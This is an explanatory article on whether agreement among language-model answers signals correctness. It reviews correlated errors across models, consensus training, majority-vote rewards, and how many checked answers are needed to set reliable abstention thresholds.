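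*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a user needs. Among cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it is the share in which both give the same wrong answer. In the remaining cases the two answers differ, so comparing them would reveal the problem. The measure is therefore the share of failures that a comparison misses. In the example with shared errors, at least one model is wrong on 28 per cent of questions and both give the same wrong answer on 7.2 per cent, so a comparison misses about a quarter of the failures.

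Ding's results for models from different companies are less encouraging, though they rest on only 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of the 14 questions both got wrong, and Claude Opus 4.7 on six of 12. These rates, 50 to 71 per cent, are higher than the 27 to 38 per cent expected if the models only shared a preference for certain answer letters. The difference was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

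GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48 to 63 per cent). These shared answers were wrong 34 to 45 per cent of the time when the other model was Haiku or Sonnet, and 21 to 27 per cent when it was Opus. GPT-4.1 alone was wrong about half the time. Comparing answers with another company's model therefore removed some errors, but a user who treated a match as confirmation would still have been wrong at least one time in five.

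Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. That figure may be somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, since a single model always matches itself. The voting result doesn't have this problem. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that at least one model had given. Giving more weight to the better models might help, but identifying them requires questions with known answers.

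### What can break a shared misconception?

Changing a question's structure can expose errors that depend on how it is asked. Shuffling the options reveals a preference for certain positions, and asking about the factors of 3691 exposed a wrong answer that had stayed the same when the original question was repeated three times. Zhang and colleagues' detection method uses this idea, comparing a model's answer with its answers to reworded questions, a second model's answers, or both. The method compares question-answer pairs rather than answers alone, because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" and "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" make the same claim.

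On two sets of open questions, the method reached AUROCs of 0.880 and 0.772, ahead of resampling by 0.138 and 0.067. On two sets of yes-or-no questions it reached 0.994 and 0.970, but one of those sets asks whether 500 different numbers are prime, and all of them are. A model that said yes to everything would help flag every wrong answer in that set. The researchers also wrote the wrong answers themselves instead of collecting them from the model, so the test doesn't show how often rewording a question changes an error the model keeps repeating.

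A model that has learned a false claim is likely to repeat it however the question is restructured. For example, a model that has learned the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will probably repeat it whether the question is "Can astronauts see the Great Wall from the Moon?" or "Which structures are visible from the Moon?" Restructuring helps here only if it leads the model to other facts it has learned that contradict the myth, such as the width of the wall and the distance to the Moon.

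Signals from inside the model might be more promising, since they don't depend on the answers differing. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. They trained a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity during the judging and predicts whether the solution is correct, and compared it with the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its verdict. A person who could review only 5 per cent of the solutions would find 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors by using the probe's ranking than by using that probability. The median gain was 7.4 points over six combinations of model and dataset.

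The probe needs labelled examples to learn from, and when Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and used it on the other, it got worse for every model. They also point out that in most of the training examples, the solutions the model judges to be correct are correct, so a probe could learn to detect either correctness or the model's judgement, and the results would look alike. If it had learned to detect the model's judgement, it would rate a misconception as right with as much confidence as agreement does. Testing a probe on unanimous errors with known answers would show which it had learned, but Gulati and Wunder didn't run that test. Signals from inside the model are more likely to catch the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, where the model can produce the right answer.

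A second model can expose a misconception that it doesn't share, because its disagreement gives the user a reason to look further. Zhang and colleagues saw smaller models correctly answer some questions that larger ones got wrong, so the second model needn't be stronger. But its errors need to have different causes, which is hard to be sure of when both models learned from much of the same text. If both repeat a widespread myth, their agreement gives the user no evidence that it's true.

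The remaining remedy is to check the answer against something outside the models. Dividing 3691 by the 17 prime numbers below 61 settles whether it is prime, and an answer about a chart can be checked against the data behind it. For the legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better models or grounding (giving the model the relevant source texts to answer from) over any form of consensus, although its comparison of votes doesn't test grounding. An outside source can contain the same myth, so a statute, a measurement or a calculation is a safer check than another article on the subject. An outside check is also the only one of these remedies that can reveal a mistake in the answer key.

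## What happens when a model is trained to agree with itself?

Training a model to agree with itself can create new unanimous errors, whereas measuring its agreement leaves its existing ones unchanged. In training, a system collects the model's answers to several rewrites of each question and takes the most common answer as the label. It then fine-tunes the model, adjusting its parameters to make that label more likely for every rewrite.

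### Two questions, one label right and one wrong

Suppose a model reads two charts, each drawn in several ways. The correct value on the first is 40, and the model answers 40 on 60 per cent of the drawings and 45 on the rest. The correct value on the second is 70, but the model answers 75 on 60 per cent of the drawings and 70 on the rest. The model's more common answers, 40 and 75, become the training labels. If training raises the probability of each label to 90 per cent, the results change as follows.

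| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration on each question | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Single answers right, first question | 60% | 90% |
| Single answers right, second question | 40% | 10% |
| Single answers right, average | 50% | 50% |
| Modal answers right | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The model is more consistent but no more accurate. On a larger collection of questions, this training moves the accuracy of single answers towards the accuracy of the vote, because the model almost always gives the answer that was already its most common one for each question. For the larger Qwen model on RENDEQ's charts, single-answer accuracy would rise from 64.4 to at most 70.1 per cent, while the vote would stay exactly as accurate as before.

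Any larger change, up or down, requires the modal answers to change. They can change because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns from one question affects its answers to others.

Chance also affects the labels. With eight samples, the less probable answer in this example wins a majority about 17 per cent of the time, and training then makes that answer more likely.

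### Gains on images, mostly without the training

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, report gains from consensus training on nine collections of questions about images. They used SmolVLM2, a family of small open models, and 1,000 questions from each collection. For each question, a program makes 16 altered copies of the input. It may rotate, blur or recolour the image or cover patches of it. It also adds typing errors to the question, deletes words or swaps sentences, and then repeats the original wording at the end. Some of these changes could hide the answer, so the copies are only assumed to be equivalent to the original.

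The model computes the probabilities for the next piece of text for each of the 16 copies, averages them, adds the most probable piece to one shared answer, and repeats. Kaya and colleagues test this averaging alone and also use the shared answer as a training label. In the second case, the model trains briefly on the label, produces a new shared answer, and trains again. It returns to its original parameters before the next question.

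The table shows the scores of the largest model, with 2.2 billion parameters.

| Collection | Original model | Averaging only | Averaging and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 74.2 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 72.9 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 73.2 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| AI2D (multiple choice) | 68.5 | 69.6 | 67.4 |
| MME-RealWorld (multiple choice) | 27.8 | 31.9 | 31.4 |
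| AMBER (yes or no) | 68.7 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| OCRVQA (short answers) | 0.0 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| GQA (short answers) | 0.0 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| COCO (captions) | 9.1 | 16.9 | 35.9 |
| Average | 43.8 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

The mean score across the nine collections rises by 6.5 points, but 4.5 of those come from averaging without any training. The other 2.0 come entirely from the captions collection. Over the remaining eight, the mean is 52.2 with averaging alone and 52.1 with training. Training lowered the score on five of the nine collections.

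The biggest gains may also reflect the form of the answers more than their content. OCRVQA and GQA require an exact match with the answer key, so a model that writes "The car is red" scores nothing if the key is "red". A score of exactly 0.0 from a model that gets 73 on TextVQA suggests this problem. The caption score counts words shared, in order, with a reference caption, so it depends on length and phrasing. On the six other collections, the original model has a mean score of 64.2, averaging raises this to 66.6, and training lowers it again to 64.9.

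Results for the smaller models are mixed. Training raised the average from 37.3 to 38.9 for the 500-million-parameter model but lowered it from 35.0 to 33.4 for the 256-million-parameter model. The smallest model's ChartQA score fell from 65.1 to 59.4 with averaging and to 55.1 with training. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that training can reduce performance where a model already does well.

The model returns to its original parameters after each question, so a wrong label can damage only the answer to that question. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the effects of training carry over from one question to the next.

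### Lasting gains on reworded prompts

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) keep the trained parameters. They used 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models and 11 datasets of text questions with fixed answer options, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question came in 4 to 15 phrasings. If more than half of the phrasings produced the same answer, that answer became the training label. Otherwise, training skipped the question.

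The F2C method has two parts. The first raises the label's probability under every template, as in the basic recipe. The second finds the templates under which the model chose the label most confidently, and moves the model's probabilities under the other templates towards its probabilities under these.

Performance is measured with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the model's choices of a category that are right with the share of that category's true members it finds. On Qwen, F2C raised average F1 by 8.9 points and pairwise agreement by 11.6. The first part of F2C alone raised them by 8.4 and 11.7, so it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. An older method, swarm distillation, pulls all templates towards their average without choosing a winning answer. It raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement. On Llama, F2C raised F1 by 8.0 points and agreement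 by 14.2.

The averages conceal large differences between collections. The table gives seven of the 11 for Qwen.

| Collection | Training questions | F1 of the labels | F1 before | F1 after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 300 | 92.8 | 81.7 | 90.8 | 81.5 | 90.7 |
| StoryCloze | 871 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 97.3 |
| WinoGrande | 10,000 | 57.6 | 54.4 | 65.0 | 68.9 | 77.3 |
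| HellaSwag | 10,000 | 37.8 | 35.4 | 70.3 | 50.9 | 77.0 |
| WSC | 430 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 41.7 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| CB | 194 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| WiC | 4,428 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 |

On WSC, CB and WiC, agreement rose with no real gain in F1, as in the two-question example. Hejabi and colleagues attribute this to unreliable labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because HellaSwag improved the most even though its labels scored about as badly as those of WSC and CB. HellaSwag had far more training questions. It also has four options where WSC has two, so a score of 38 is further above chance.

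On HellaSwag, StoryCloze and WinoGrande, the trained model scored higher than the labels it was trained on. The comparison is rough because Hejabi and colleagues scored the labels and the model on different questions, but sharpening alone couldn't produce a gap like the one on HellaSwag. The correct labels may all fit one rule while the wrong ones fit none, in which case a model trained on thousands of labels could learn the rule. The experiments don't test this explanation.

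Hejabi and colleagues trained the model without labels, but they used correct answers to select the final version. They saved several versions during training and kept the one with the highest F1 on validation questions with known answers. This selection can reject a version that training has damaged.

They also tested models on collections the models hadn't trained on. F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations, by 7.6 points on average. But for this test they trained no models on CB, WSC or WiC, because performance there had been weak. The results are therefore little evidence of how a model trained on mostly wrong labels performs on other collections.

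### Losses on redrawn charts

Khanbayov and Kurban tried the method on the larger Qwen model and got the opposite result. They used low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They trained the model three times through 250 questions about bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line and scatter charts, using its own majority answer over eight drawings as the label. They held out another 100 questions, about pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, for testing.

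They ran the training five times, three times with different random seeds on one generated dataset and once on each of two others. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Training families, one drawing | Training families, vote | Held-out families, one drawing | Held-out families, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
| First | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
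| First | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Second | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| Third | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

Only two of the 20 changes are gains, and both are small. The direction of the changes is more certain than their exact sizes. A vote on 100 questions can change only by whole points, so a figure such as 27.2 must come from an average or a different count, which the paper doesn't explain. An earlier set of runs used the faulty charts, all made with Matplotlib, and showed broadly the same pattern, so the damage doesn't depend on switching plotting libraries.

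The scatter charts most resemble the second question in the example. Before training, the model was right on only 20 to 32 per cent of scatter drawings, so most of its labels for them were probably wrong. Training reduced accuracy on these drawings to between 0 and 6 per cent on the second and third datasets, as if the correct minority answers had disappeared. Accuracy stayed about the same in the three runs on the first dataset. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that the objective taught the model to stick more firmly to its wrong answers, though the strength of this effect depended on the dataset.

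Sharpening can't explain the main result, however. If training had only strengthened each modal answer, voting accuracy wouldn't have changed. But it fell in every run, and most on chart families that the model hadn't trained on. The model had done comparatively well on these, so it had few wrong modal answers to strengthen. Training on the other charts must have turned right modal answers into wrong ones. The wrong labels may have taught the model an error that carried over to the new families, or three passes through a few hundred questions may have made it worse at reading charts regardless of the labels.

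Training on the correct answers with the same settings would separate these explanations, but Khanbayov and Kurban report no such run. There is some evidence that correct labels don't prevent a loss of accuracy. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) used supervised training to make three small models answer paraphrased questions consistently. Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent on mathematics, but its accuracy fell from 73.8 to 68.5 per cent. The other two models became more accurate.

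### Which difference explains the opposite results?

The three consensus experiments differ in many ways at once.

| | Kaya and colleagues | Hejabi and colleagues | Khanbayov and Kurban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.256 to 2.2 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
| Inputs | altered photographs, diagrams and charts | text templates | redrawn charts |
| Source of the label | averaged probabilities | majority of 4 to 15 answers | majority of 8 answers |
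| Training questions | one, then reset | 194 to 10,000 | 250 |
| Use of known answers | to choose the settings | to choose the best version | none described |

Khanbayov and Kurban expect consensus training to help only where agreement already tracks correctness closely. Starting accuracy should matter for the same reason, but it can't explain the difference by itself. The larger Qwen model's vote was right on 70 per cent of RENDEQ's questions, while performance on WinoGrande improved with labels whose F1 was only 57.6.

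They also contrast their charts with the natural images in the earlier work. But training raised the scores of Kaya and colleagues' two larger models on ChartQA, so charts themselves aren't the obstacle.

Only one of the differences, the level of aggregation, has been tested almost directly, and that test involved no training. Using eight altered copies, Kaya and colleagues got an average score of 47.9 by averaging probabilities and 40.9 by majority vote over complete answers. The whole gap comes from AI2D, where averaging scored 68.8 and the vote scored 3.6. A score that low on multiple-choice questions suggests that the software failed to process the answers properly. Without AI2D, the vote is slightly ahead, at 45.5 to 45.2. Aggregation is therefore an unlikely explanation, although neither group compared the two kinds of label in training.

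Training on little data doesn't by itself make a model worse, since performance on COPA improved with 300 questions. But COPA's labels were mostly right. A few hundred questions with many wrong labels may be the worst combination, because there are too few correct labels to outweigh the errors.

The two safeguards are the most plausible explanations. Resetting the model after every question keeps damage from spreading, and choosing a version by its score on questions with known answers discards damaged versions. Khanbayov and Kurban describe neither safeguard, and no experiment here tested whether the gains survive when one is removed.

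Training only on questions with high agreement would make the labels more accurate. On RENDEQ, the larger Qwen model's unanimous answers were right 90 per cent of the time. But the model would learn least from these questions, because it already gives the label on every drawing. The remaining wrong labels would be its unanimous errors.

### Agreement as a reward

Reinforcement learning can use the same signal. The model generates several solutions to a question, and the system gives a reward of 1 to each solution that reaches the most common final answer and 0 to the others. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The model learns from its own full solutions, whereas the chart experiment used short answers.

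A related method uses ordinary fine-tuning. Hejabi and colleagues report that in 2023 Huang and colleagues sampled several solutions per question from a model, kept all those that reached the majority answer and trained the model on them. This improved its performance on GSM8K's arithmetic problems by up to 7.7 per cent.

The average reward for a question is the agreement among the model's answers, whether or not they are correct. A model that solves every problem earns the full reward, but so does a model that answers "1" to everything. Taking the majority answer from reworded versions of the question doesn't fix this problem, because the second model answers "1" to those too.

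A model that starts out mostly right will mostly receive rewards for right answers, at least at first. But the system keeps recalculating the majority answer from the model's latest outputs, so once a wrong answer becomes the majority answer to a question, the reward strengthens it. Comparing answers across different questions can reveal the simplest kind of collapse without labels, because the model begins to give the same answer to unrelated problems. If the model instead settles on a different wrong answer for each question, only testing it on questions with known answers would reveal the failure.

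Hejabi and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned Qwen model had collapsed, meaning that it had gained agreement by treating all questions alike. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average distance between the model's internal representations of the two classes rose from 0.028 to 0.032, so the model still distinguished the classes and had not collapsed.

### A ranking can improve while the answers get worse

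Training also changes how well agreement predicts correctness. In Khanbayov and Kurban's five runs, the AUROC of agreement fell by between 0.014 and 0.124 on the training families and rose by between 0.009 and 0.100 on the held-out families.

Part of the fall in AUROC may come from their definition of a correct question, which counts sets with badly scattered answers as wrong and so raises the AUROC for agreement. Sharpening leaves fewer such sets, which makes this effect smaller.

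Agreement on held-out families rose in every run, even though accuracy fell. A hypothetical set of 100 questions shows how these changes can occur together.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right, agreement 8/8 | 40 | 60 |
| Right, agreement 6/8 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong, agreement 8/8 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong, agreement 6/8 | 10 | 20 |

After training, accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent, average agreement rises from 0.88 to 0.95, and AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.75. A system that accepts only unanimous answers would accept 20 wrong answers instead of 10, and the accuracy of its accepted answers would fall from 80 to 75 per cent. A threshold chosen before training therefore can't be trusted afterwards, even if AUROC has improved.

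Agreement can also lose its value as evidence when training succeeds. On WinoGrande, F2C raised the Llama model's F1 from 52.2 to 66.8 and its pairwise agreement from 80.9 to 98.9 per cent. With five templates and two options, those rates mean the templates disagreed on between 32 and 48 per cent of questions before training and on fewer than 3 per cent afterwards. If F1 is close to accuracy here, about a third of the trained model's answers were still wrong, and in nearly all of those cases the five templates gave the same wrong answer.

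## How many checked answers does it take to rely on agreement?

A few hundred checked answers can show how often a model is wrong when its answers agree. Some checking is unavoidable, because two collections of questions can have the same pattern of agreement even though the unanimous answers are 86 per cent right in one and 14 per cent right in the other. But the checked answers are only needed to estimate the error rate among the answers a system would accept, which takes far fewer examples than training a model.

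### What a sample can rule out

If a person checks 300 unanimous answers, drawn at random, and finds no errors, the error rate for unanimous answers is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 correct answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. For any error-free sample of n answers, the upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence is about 3/n.

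If some of the checked answers are wrong, reaching the same conclusion requires a larger sample. The table shows how many answers must be checked to establish, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below a given limit.

| Errors found | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

On RENDEQ's charts, about 41 of the larger Qwen model's 430 unanimous answers were wrong, which puts the error rate among such answers between about 7 and 13 per cent. If only a quarter as many answers had been checked and 10 of 107 were wrong, the range would be about 5 to 17 per cent. That would still show that unanimous answers on these charts are well short of 99 per cent reliable.

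Only the accepted answers need checking. The larger Qwen model was unanimous on 41 per cent of questions, so it would have to answer about 730 questions to produce 300 unanimous answers, and a person would check only those 300. InternVL2 was unanimous less often, so it would have to answer about 1,100 questions, but a person would still check only 300 answers.

### Choosing a threshold and testing it

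Measuring the error rate at one level of agreement is simple, but choosing the level takes more care, because the threshold that looks best on a sample does so partly by chance. The following procedure allows for this.

1. Draw questions at random from those the system will actually receive, not from a convenient benchmark.
2. Fix the model version, the instructions, the method of making rewrites, K and the rule for matching answers.
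3. Find the correct answers and score what the system would return, which is the modal answer, or the median for numbers. (The chart experiments instead asked whether most of the eight answers were right.)
4. Split the questions into two halves at random. On the first half, plot the error rate among accepted answers against the share of questions answered, and choose a threshold.
5. Apply that threshold to the second half, once, and calculate the upper limit on its error rate.

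Suppose the 1,050 chart questions are split into two similar halves and the target is an error rate below 15 per cent. On the first half, accepting the larger Qwen model's answers when at least seven of eight match gives an error rate of 12.6 per cent. On the second half, the same threshold gives about 40 errors in 320 accepted answers. The upper limit is then 16 per cent, so the threshold fails. Requiring all eight to match would have given about 20 errors in 215 and an upper limit of 13 per cent. It is therefore better to choose the threshold using its upper limit on the first half rather than its error rate. Trying a second threshold after the first fails is a second test on the same data, so the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

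*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses held-out questions to tune a threshold for the share of answers that match the most common one, but many studies of agreement skip this step. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they did not test a threshold on held-out charts, although a deployed system would need such a test. Arana and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for the entropy of the answers, a measure of their scatter, on the same 520 combinations of model and prompt they used to report accuracy. They found that any threshold up to 0.5 gave 81.0 per cent coverage and 90.5 per cent accuracy, and concluded that the threshold needs no careful tuning.

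That stability comes from having only five answers per prompt. Five matching answers have an entropy of 0, and the next possible pattern, four against one, has an entropy of just over 0.5. Every threshold in between therefore accepts the same prompts, so the choice was whether to accept a single dissenting answer. A threshold of 0.6 accepts the four-to-one splits, which raises coverage to 94.2 per cent and lowers accuracy to 84.2 per cent. These figures imply that the majority answer was right in only about 32 of roughly 69 four-to-one splits.

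AUROC is a poor guide to this choice because it summarizes every threshold, but a system uses only one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors a reviewer would catch, averaged over all review budgets from 0 to 100 per cent. In one of their comparisons, two scores had no clear difference in AUROC, but when people could review only 5 per cent of the answers, they caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors with one score than with the other.

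### Guarantees that use checked answers

Conformal methods build the safety margin into the choice of threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, score a response by how many other sampled responses match it. The system answers if the count reaches a threshold. Given n checked questions and a tolerated rate α, they choose the lowest threshold for which

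(questions answered wrongly + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for a wrong answer to the next question. The chance that the system answers that question wrongly is then at most α, if the new question and the checked ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. Questions drawn at random from one pool are exchangeable. With 500 checked questions and α at 5 per cent, the rule allows up to 24 wrong answers.

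This rate is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the larger Qwen model answered only when its answers to all versions of a question agreed, it would answer 41 of 1,050 chart questions wrongly. The formula gives 42/1,051, or 4.0 per cent, which meets a 5 per cent limit even though 9.5 per cent of the answers users received would be wrong.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use this rate because raising the threshold can never increase it. Raising the threshold can increase the error rate among accepted answers, as in the six-question example, where requiring unanimity raised it from 1/3 to 1/2. They point out that Geifman and El-Yaniv's search method, which targets that error rate, can therefore miss its target.

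The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible samples of checked answers, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. For 95 per cent confidence in the threshold from a particular sample of 500, an exact binomial bound allows 16 wrong answers instead of 24. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, adds 5.5 percentage points to the observed error rate, so it couldn't confirm a 5 per cent limit even if the sample contained no errors.

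Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, with ten extra responses per question. They report that it kept the error rate within the chosen limit. On a collection that included long answers, it abstained less often than a method based on the response's log-probability, and on short answers the two did about equally well. When they checked 100 long answers by hand, they found that a standard word-overlap score had graded 45 wrongly. A language model with a tuned cut-off made 4 mistakes, and they allow up to 5 percentage points in the true error rate for its grading mistakes. Anyone who automates the checking has to make a similar allowance.

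Other methods directly limit the error rate among accepted answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) starts from a fixed list of thresholds and assumes independent questions from one source. At any one threshold, the number of errors among the accepted answers then follows a binomial distribution, as in the sample-size table above. Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. The usual correction, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe, divides the permitted failure probability by the number of thresholds. With eight thresholds, the error-free sample needed for a 1 per cent limit grows from 299 to 505. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) tries many thresholds without this correction, so it claims no formal guarantee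 and relies on a held-out test.

When no threshold meets the target, the method in *LEC* (2025) abstains on every question. This would probably happen with the larger Qwen model on these charts if at most 5 per cent of accepted answers may be wrong, because even its unanimous answers are wrong more often than that.

### Certificates that use none

Other methods need no labels and work on one question at a time. They collect answers until the most common one seems secure, which saves money on easy questions. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a simple rule that starts by treating every split between the two leading answers as equally plausible, and stops when the probability that the leader would keep its majority is high enough. At a cut-off of 95 per cent, four matching answers are enough. But if a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, its first four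 will match one time in eight, so the cut-off doesn't limit mistakes to 5 per cent.

A stricter rule must stay valid however often someone looks at the results. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) builds such a rule from an imaginary bet. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and repeatedly stakes half of the current total on a target answer, such as 45, against its closest rival. The total grows by half when the target appears, halves when the rival appears, and otherwise stays the same. If the rival is at least as probable as the target, the gambler doesn't gain on average, and the chance of ever reaching 60 units is at most 1 in 60. Eleven target answers in a row are enough to reach 60 units, and about two more are needed for each time the rival appears.

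The limit of 60 comes from dividing an allowed error of 5 per cent among three possible mistakes. CITE could be wrong about the rival, overestimate the target's probability, or miss a common answer that hasn't appeared yet. The actual method mixes bets of several sizes and checks for all three mistakes. It assumes the answers are independent draws and that someone names the target before sampling begins.

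On questions from emergency medicine, CITE certified an answer from Qwen3-30B in at least 98 per cent of cases, after about 12 answers on average. It needs many more when the leading answers have similar probabilities, and halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number. In one simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, it took 234 answers on average. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that stopping rules with such guarantees can require too many answers to be practical.

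*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that an older method, the Martingale Majority Certificate, can certify an answer only if the model gives it more than half the time. If a model answers "40" on 30 per cent of attempts and gives each other answer on at most 5 per cent, CITE can certify 40 as the most probable answer, but the older method can't. On a set of olympiad-level science questions, CITE issued about twice as many certificates as the older method when both could use up to 1,024 answers.

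Both certificates concern the model's answer probabilities, which Ota and colleagues explicitly distinguish from correctness. A model that always reads the wrong bar would still get a valid certificate for its answer, 45. The methods that use checked answers do address correctness, but only as an average over many questions, so they can't establish that a particular answer is true. A system can combine the two by using a stopping rule to determine how many answers to collect, then checking a sample of the certified answers.

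### What makes the checked sample misleading

A guarantee from checked answers covers questions like the ones in the sample. Suppose a model's unanimous answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time on familiar topics and 30 per cent of the time on a new one. If 5 per cent of the unanimous answers in the sample are on the new topic, the overall error rate is 3.4 per cent. If that share later grows to 30 per cent, the error rate rises to 10.4 per cent, even though the model, the threshold and the agreement scores have not changed.

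Even if the mix of topics stays stable, users who ask mostly about the hard topic get much worse answers than average. Methods such as the one in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) aim to control the error rate within each group, but every group then needs its own checked answers. An error-free sample of 300 for each of RENDEQ's seven chart families would take 2,100 checked answers.

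Changing the model also invalidates the sample. Gulati and Wunder recommend validating a score again after any change to the model, the data or the way the system runs. That includes replacing the model that writes the rewordings, which can change how many of them no longer mean the same as the original. Regular checks can catch unannounced changes. If a monthly check of 59 newly accepted answers finds no errors, the upper limit stays at 5 per cent for that month.

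Checked answers provide less evidence when many of the questions depend on the same piece of knowledge. Suppose the 300 checked answers cover 30 facts, with ten questions about each, and a model that is wrong about a fact gets all ten wrong. The sample then holds only 30 independent results, so if none is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If the correlation between errors on the same fact is only 0.2, the 300 answers are equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the limit is about 3 per cent.

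Arana and colleagues' 421 unanimous answers have this weakness because they come from four models answering the same 130 prompts. Three of the models got 20 of the 30 format prompts right, which suggests they may have failed on the same ones. The remedy is to sample more facts instead of more questions about each, and to keep all questions about one fact in the same half when splitting the data, so that the second half is a real test and not a repeat of the first.

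### More answers, more labels or an outside check?

Collecting K answers takes about K times as much computation as collecting one, and each doubling of K helps less than the last. On RENDEQ's charts, going from two drawings to four raised the AUROC of agreement by about 0.08 to 0.10, and going from four to eight raised it by 0.04 to 0.06. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest four as a compromise. They have withdrawn an earlier estimate that four drawings gave about 90 per cent of the benefit of eight. The pattern is similar for code. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, generating 50 programs per task instead of 10 exposed 8 percentage points more of the tasks with errors.

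At a fixed K, the first improvement to try is making the rewrites more varied while preserving their meaning. Voting across eight drawings of a chart improved accuracy, whereas voting across eight resampled answers to one drawing barely changed it. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* applies the same idea to mathematics by having the model solve a problem once in words and once as a program. If the two answers match, the system treats this as strong evidence and can stop early.

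Labels are a one-off cost, so their cost per question falls as the number of questions grows. Suppose a model's answer costs 1 cent and a person charges 2 dollars to check one. For 100,000 questions, raising K from four to eight costs 4,000 dollars, while checking 300 answers costs 600 dollars. Without the labels, nobody would know whether the extra answers made the accepted ones reliable enough. The same labels can also show whether adding token probability to agreement improves the ranking. For a job of only 400 questions, having a person check every answer that matters makes more sense than calibrating.

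Once most of the remaining errors are unanimous, neither more answers nor more labels will reduce them much. Arana and colleagues reached that point when they asked the models to reason step by step whenever the five answers differed, which raised accuracy from 80.6 to 92.3 per cent. The remaining errors, 40 cases out of 520, equal the number of unanimous errors, to which the rule did not apply. Applying the same step to every prompt used 29 per cent more tokens and raised accuracy to 100 per cent. That perfect score is hard to trust fully, since it includes 200 answers to multiple-choice questions, and part of the gain probably comes from step-by-step reasoning itself. Still, because the answers agreed, the models did not use step-by-step reasoning on 40 errors that it could have fixed.

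An outside check can find errors of this kind, but many answers have to be checked if the checks can't be targeted. To bring the larger Qwen model's error rate on unanimous charts from 9.5 to 5 per cent, someone would have to check and correct nearly half of those answers, chosen at random. Some checks can be automated. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* cites theoretical work in which halving the gap between the two leading answers quadruples the number of samples that voting needs, but only doubles the number needed when a verifier picks the answer. Where a cheap and trustworthy verifier exists, as it does for testing whether 3691 is prime, it is a better use of money than a larger K.
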